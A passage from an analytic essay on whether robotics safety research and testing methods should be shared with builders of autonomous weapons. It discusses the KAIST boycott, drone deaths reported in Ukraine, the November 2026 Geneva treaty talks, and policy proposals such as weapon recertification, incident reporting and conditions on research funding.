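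The boycott succeeded quickly and with little effort, probably because a leading university depends on foreign colleagues. But its demand was narrow, so KAIST kept the centre and could still work on weapons that a person controls. There is no public evidence that KAIST broke its promise, but the boycotters had no right to inspect its work, so outsiders can't be sure.

### Objections

Some roboticists worry that limits on publication would damage the field more than they would restrain weapons. Righetti and Boulanin largely share this worry. In a shorter version of their argument for IEEE Spectrum, they write that losing access to platforms such as ROS would be devastating. They also warn that laboratories, companies or governments could use screening as an excuse to keep their work secret. This matters particularly to rescue teams, because a volunteer group lacks the resources to write its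 own navigation software, and outside researchers can't find bugs in code they aren't allowed to read.

The burden would also fall unevenly. A large company has lawyers to fill in a risk assessment, while a doctoral student has little time for one. Controlled access favours people from well-known institutions, so a volunteer rescuer in a poor country may struggle to prove who they are. A state army can usually write the software itself and doesn't need access. Commercial promises have the same problem. A Spot cost about $75,000 when online sales began, and its contract lets the manufacturer switch it off. Unitree launched the Go2 at $1,600. Anyone who wants to put a rifle on a robot dog will find the Go2 more attractive on both price and contract terms.

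Other critics reject the premise that roboticists should avoid weapons. They argue that a country under attack has a right to defend itself, and that engineers who can help have a duty to do so. This argument is hard to dismiss in Ukraine's case. Righetti and Boulanin accept that cheap drones and open software have arguably empowered Ukrainians defending their country. A blanket ban on arming robots would treat those Ukrainians the same as the army that invaded them. Clearpath's original promise suits this situation better than the 2022 pledge because it left room for weapons under human control.

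The duty to help a defender is a weaker argument for publishing everything, though, because code on a public website is just as useful to Russia as to Ukraine. An engineer who wants to help Ukraine can instead work for a Ukrainian drone maker or give it code privately.

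## Do shared safety methods make weapons less harmful or easier to field?

An engineer can help a drone maker with its testing as well as its code, and testing sounds like the more innocent work. Better tests should mean that the drones kill fewer of the wrong people, but a general might also decide to buy the drones because of those tests.

### Two arguments

The argument for sharing safety methods with weapon builders, which we can call the harm-reduction argument, has four premises:

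1. Armies will build and use autonomous weapons whatever safety researchers do.
2. Better tests and fallbacks could prevent some of the harm.
3. Armies that get better methods will use them.
4. Armies won't use the weapons so much more as a result that the total harm rises.

The claim about tests has the best support. Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, expects AI in weapons to have the same reliability problems as AI in self-driving cars, and therefore wants rigorous testing and governance "rather than outright bans" (*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026).

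The opposing argument, the legitimation argument, also has four premises:

1. Doubts about reliability help to keep autonomous weapons out of use.
2. Shared safety methods reduce those doubts.
3. A weapon with a certificate looks acceptable, so governments become less likely to prohibit it.
4. Governments should prohibit some autonomous weapons however reliable they are.

The US Air Force's 2010 report on the lack of verification methods supports the claim about doubts. The case for prohibition has more prominent backers in the UN and the Red Cross, which jointly appealed for bans and restrictions on 25 August 2026 (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people autonomously. If that is a moral line, a weapon that is right 99.9% of the time still crosses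 it, so better test results would not answer the objection.

The claim about certificates is the weak point. Extensive test results could plausibly reassure a parliament, but there seems to be no documented case where a civilian safety method led a government to field a weapon.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The UN and the Red Cross did not ask for a blanket ban, and Cummings considers generative AI and AI agents "highly unsuitable for weapons systems". The two camps would probably disagree most about a weapon that attacks people and passes every test.

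### How far does the comparison with cars go?

Cummings lists several ways self-driving software fails. It can "hallucinate", or detect things that aren't there. It handles uncertainty badly and makes poor plans. It also has latent failure modes, faults that stay hidden until particular conditions trigger them. Generative AI adds non-determinism, meaning the same input can produce different outputs, so one successful test is weaker evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

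Cummings concludes that developers have to test in the real world, because a simulator contains only the conditions that someone thought to put in it. Rescue researchers learned much the same when their detector did worse on later searches of Mount Učka, and the warning also applies to REBAR, a simulated weapons benchmark. Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges and work together on standard evaluation protocols.

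A test range would improve testing of everything a weapon shares with a car or a rescue robot. Testers could drive the weapon through dust, chill its battery and jam its radio. Its choice of targets is harder to test. A car company can learn from ordinary trips, nearly all of which should end with nobody hurt, but a weapon's ordinary use is to attack. Volunteers who pretend to surrender on a range may not behave much like frightened people in a war.

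It is also harder to learn from a weapon's failures. A car crash usually leaves a wreck, a data log and a police report. An exploding drone destroys its own recorder, and if the enemy has jammed its radio, it can't transmit its data first. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that nobody can then verify what the drone detected or targeted, even after the strike.

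Cummings prefers tests to bans because AI has so many civilian uses, but this reason isn't very convincing. A treaty could prohibit using software to choose people to attack without restricting the same software in cars. A separate objection is that it would be hard to check whether armies obeyed.

### What has happened in Ukraine?

Two detailed reports from the war in Ukraine describe deaths caused by drones that no person was steering, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

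The older case became public on 10 June 2026 in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Around mid-2024, Ukraine reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut, where they switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

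Nobody seems to have watched the autonomous drones kill anyone. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that people flew other drones over the area afterwards, found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That inference is fairly weak, because the front line is full of artillery and piloted drones that could also have killed them. A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

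In the other case, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes from press reports, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with an Nvidia chip that anyone can buy.

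| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones chose and killed Russian soldiers in 2024 | One manufacturer's account, and bodies found later | Alleged |
| A Russian drone with no operator link killed three civilians in July 2026 | Forensic analysis, reported by the press | Well supported |
| That drone chose to attack people | None, since its target was fuel tanks | Unsupported |
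| Armies now use such weapons widely | None; even activists describe only select instances | Unsupported |

As of the August appeal, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons. New Scientist's "first time" claim is also doubtful, because in 2021 a UN panel had already reported a case in Libya.

The 2024 test can support both arguments. If the account is true, doubts about reliability didn't stop Ukraine from trying the weapon. But they may have helped stop Ukraine from using it again, since drones that attack everything in an area can kill civilians or their own side's soldiers.

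The Zaporizhzhia deaths are a harder case. The drone apparently failed to avoid an obstacle, a problem rescue researchers work on. With better navigation, it might have missed the building and spared those three people, but it might also have reached the propane tanks and killed whoever was near them. A shared method would have made the drone more dependable, but whether it would have made the drone less harmful depends on who was at the petrol station.

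### Simple weapons don't need the help

The easiest autonomous weapon to build is one that doesn't distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that an anti-personnel mine is already autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. "Terminator mode", as Kokhanovskyy describes it, is a flying version of the same idea. Its builders need software that finds targets but none that checks whether an attack is lawful. Simple weapons aren't always the most harmful, since a gun that shoots only at incoming missiles has a simple task and rarely encounters civilians. But among weapons used against people, the simplest design is also the least likely to comply with the law.

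A builder who wants to kill everything in an area has no use for a better test of target recognition, so shared methods reduce harm only where an army already wants to be careful. This is a problem for the harm-reduction argument. It is equally a problem for the legitimation argument, because withholding the methods doesn't hinder careless builders and mostly hinders armies that would have tested their weapons.

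What remains is whether careful armies would use the weapons much more. If an army makes *n* attacks and each hits *h* wrong people on average, the total is *n* × *h*. Suppose better methods reduce *h* by a fraction *f*. The total still falls as long as the number of attacks grows by less than a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

In the imaginary town from earlier, where 50 of the 1,000 people were lawful targets, a weapon that attacked everyone would hit 950 wrong people. One that used the classifier would hit 47 or 48, which is 95% fewer. But an army that used the second weapon in 20 such towns would hit as many wrong people as the first weapon would in one.

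Defenders of harm reduction can point to the 95%. Opponents can reply that no decent army would have used the first weapon, but an official might be tempted to approve the second, even though more than half of the people it attacked would not be lawful targets. The result also depends on what the new attacks replace. If they replace shelling, more of them could still save lives. There seem to be no good estimates of how much testing changes either number, so confident claims about the overall effect are probably guesses.

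### Two more years in Geneva

A treaty could settle part of this question by prohibiting the worst weapons. The UN and the Red Cross had hoped for progress toward one at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. At the conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

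The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of talks from the point of view of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

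Under the final text, a group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it is legally binding. Conference president Julien Thöni told AFP that the process should work out which weapons can be forbidden and which can be regulated (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Safety methods could matter a great deal for the regulated weapons, because a rule that requires testing needs tests that states accept.

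In the short term, the outcome strengthens the harm-reduction argument, since nobody can count on a treaty to keep these weapons off the battlefield before 2029. But it also gives opponents of a treaty two more years to present national testing as an adequate substitute. States that want binding rules sooner could write a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold suggests. Opponents could not veto it, but Russia and the United States could stay out.

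### Shared basic tests

Governments can improve how they test robots without waiting for a treaty. The easiest step is to agree on common tests for brakes, batteries, lost radio links and emergency stops. NIST and ASTM already have many of these tests, and defence ministries use some of them. The ministries would mainly have to add tests for jamming and false signals, preferably on the physical ranges that Cummings proposes.

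Armies won't want rivals to know where their robots fail, so they should share the methods and keep some of the results private. The more serious danger is that a manufacturer will advertise an armed robot as "tested to international standards" when the tests covered only its tracks. ASTM could reduce this risk by requiring every report to state that the result is not evidence about the use of a weapon. With that condition, shared basic tests are worth having because they prevent accidents and add little to the case for letting software choose targets.

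### A new certificate for a new payload

A certificate should lapse when someone arms the robot. The issuing body would have to write this into the certificate's terms, and the army would have to get a new certificate before using the robot. This would extend the rule on changed configurations in NIST's guide.

Soldiers who mount a gun on a supply robot at the front will not wait for safety certification. A defence ministry could partly solve this problem by testing common combinations of robot and gun in advance and supplying them as kits. Some units would still improvise, and the ministry would have to decide whether to punish them during a war.

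The rule also needs to cover software changes, not just new payloads. The Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly needed only a mode switch, and no new parts, to go from ordinary flight to attacking anything they found. A software update that lets a robot select targets should therefore cancel its certificate, just as adding a machine gun does.

### Separate evidence for targeting

No amount of evidence about driving, searching or stopping should count as evidence that a weapon attacks the right targets. Defence ministries would have to demand a separate file on targeting, and the lawyers who carry out weapons reviews would have to refuse approval without one. The file should give error rates for each kind of place, in darkness and against an enemy trying to fool the software. After Zaporizhzhia, it should also cover what the weapon hits when it fails to reach its target.

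The file has to be complete before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once an enemy jams a drone, only what people did beforehand can count as human control. The operators may have chosen a type of target, such as fuel tanks, without seeing the particular tanks.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable for them. Liability would give the companies a reason to do the tests properly, but it could also give them a reason to hide bad results, so a liability law would need to require them to disclose failures to the buyer.

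This proposal carries the greatest risk of legitimising attacks on people by software, because officials who argue about whether 99% or 99.9% is good enough for such attacks have already accepted that software may carry them out. A government that takes the red line seriously should first rule out these attacks and then require targeting evidence for weapons that attack objects. This order sacrifices little safety, because evidence that a weapon can recognise a lawful human target is mostly unobtainable, unlike evidence that it can recognise a radar.

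### Incident reporting

Incident reports would help both sides of the debate, since nobody currently knows how often these weapons fail. Manufacturers would have to build in recorders, and armies would have to report the data to someone outside the chain of command.

The 2024 test shows how a public database can present a weakly sourced claim as confirmed. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, called it the "first confirmed" case of AI causing deaths in combat, although the account came from one drone maker. (The OECD says the monitor's entries don't represent its official views.) Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still included the caveat "if confirmed". A useful database would grade each entry by its evidence, so that readers could tell a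 manufacturer's claim from a forensic examination of wreckage.

Armies have reasons not to report failures. An enemy could exploit a published weakness, and a report of dead civilians could become evidence in a trial. It would be more realistic to start with failures unrelated to weapons, such as brakes that weaken in the cold. The army could report these to the manufacturer, which would have to warn every owner of the same model, including fire services. Attacks that harm civilians need an outside investigator, because an army has too much to lose from reporting them honestly.

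### Conditions on funding

Funders can act fastest because they only need to change their contracts. DARPA, the European Commission and national research agencies could require every robotics project to publish its failures and list the uses its evidence doesn't cover. They could also refuse to fund software that selects people to attack. The European Defence Fund already does this unless a person keeps meaningful control.

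Funding conditions bind only those who take the money. A company can get funding elsewhere, and anyone can read a published method. Conditions that go too far could also hurt rescue research. A small laboratory couldn't keep a promise that no army would ever use its navigation software, for example, and similar company pledges have achieved little once a robot has been sold. A duty to publish failures is more practical because the laboratory can fulfil it alone, and a rescue team can use the results even if an army reads them too.
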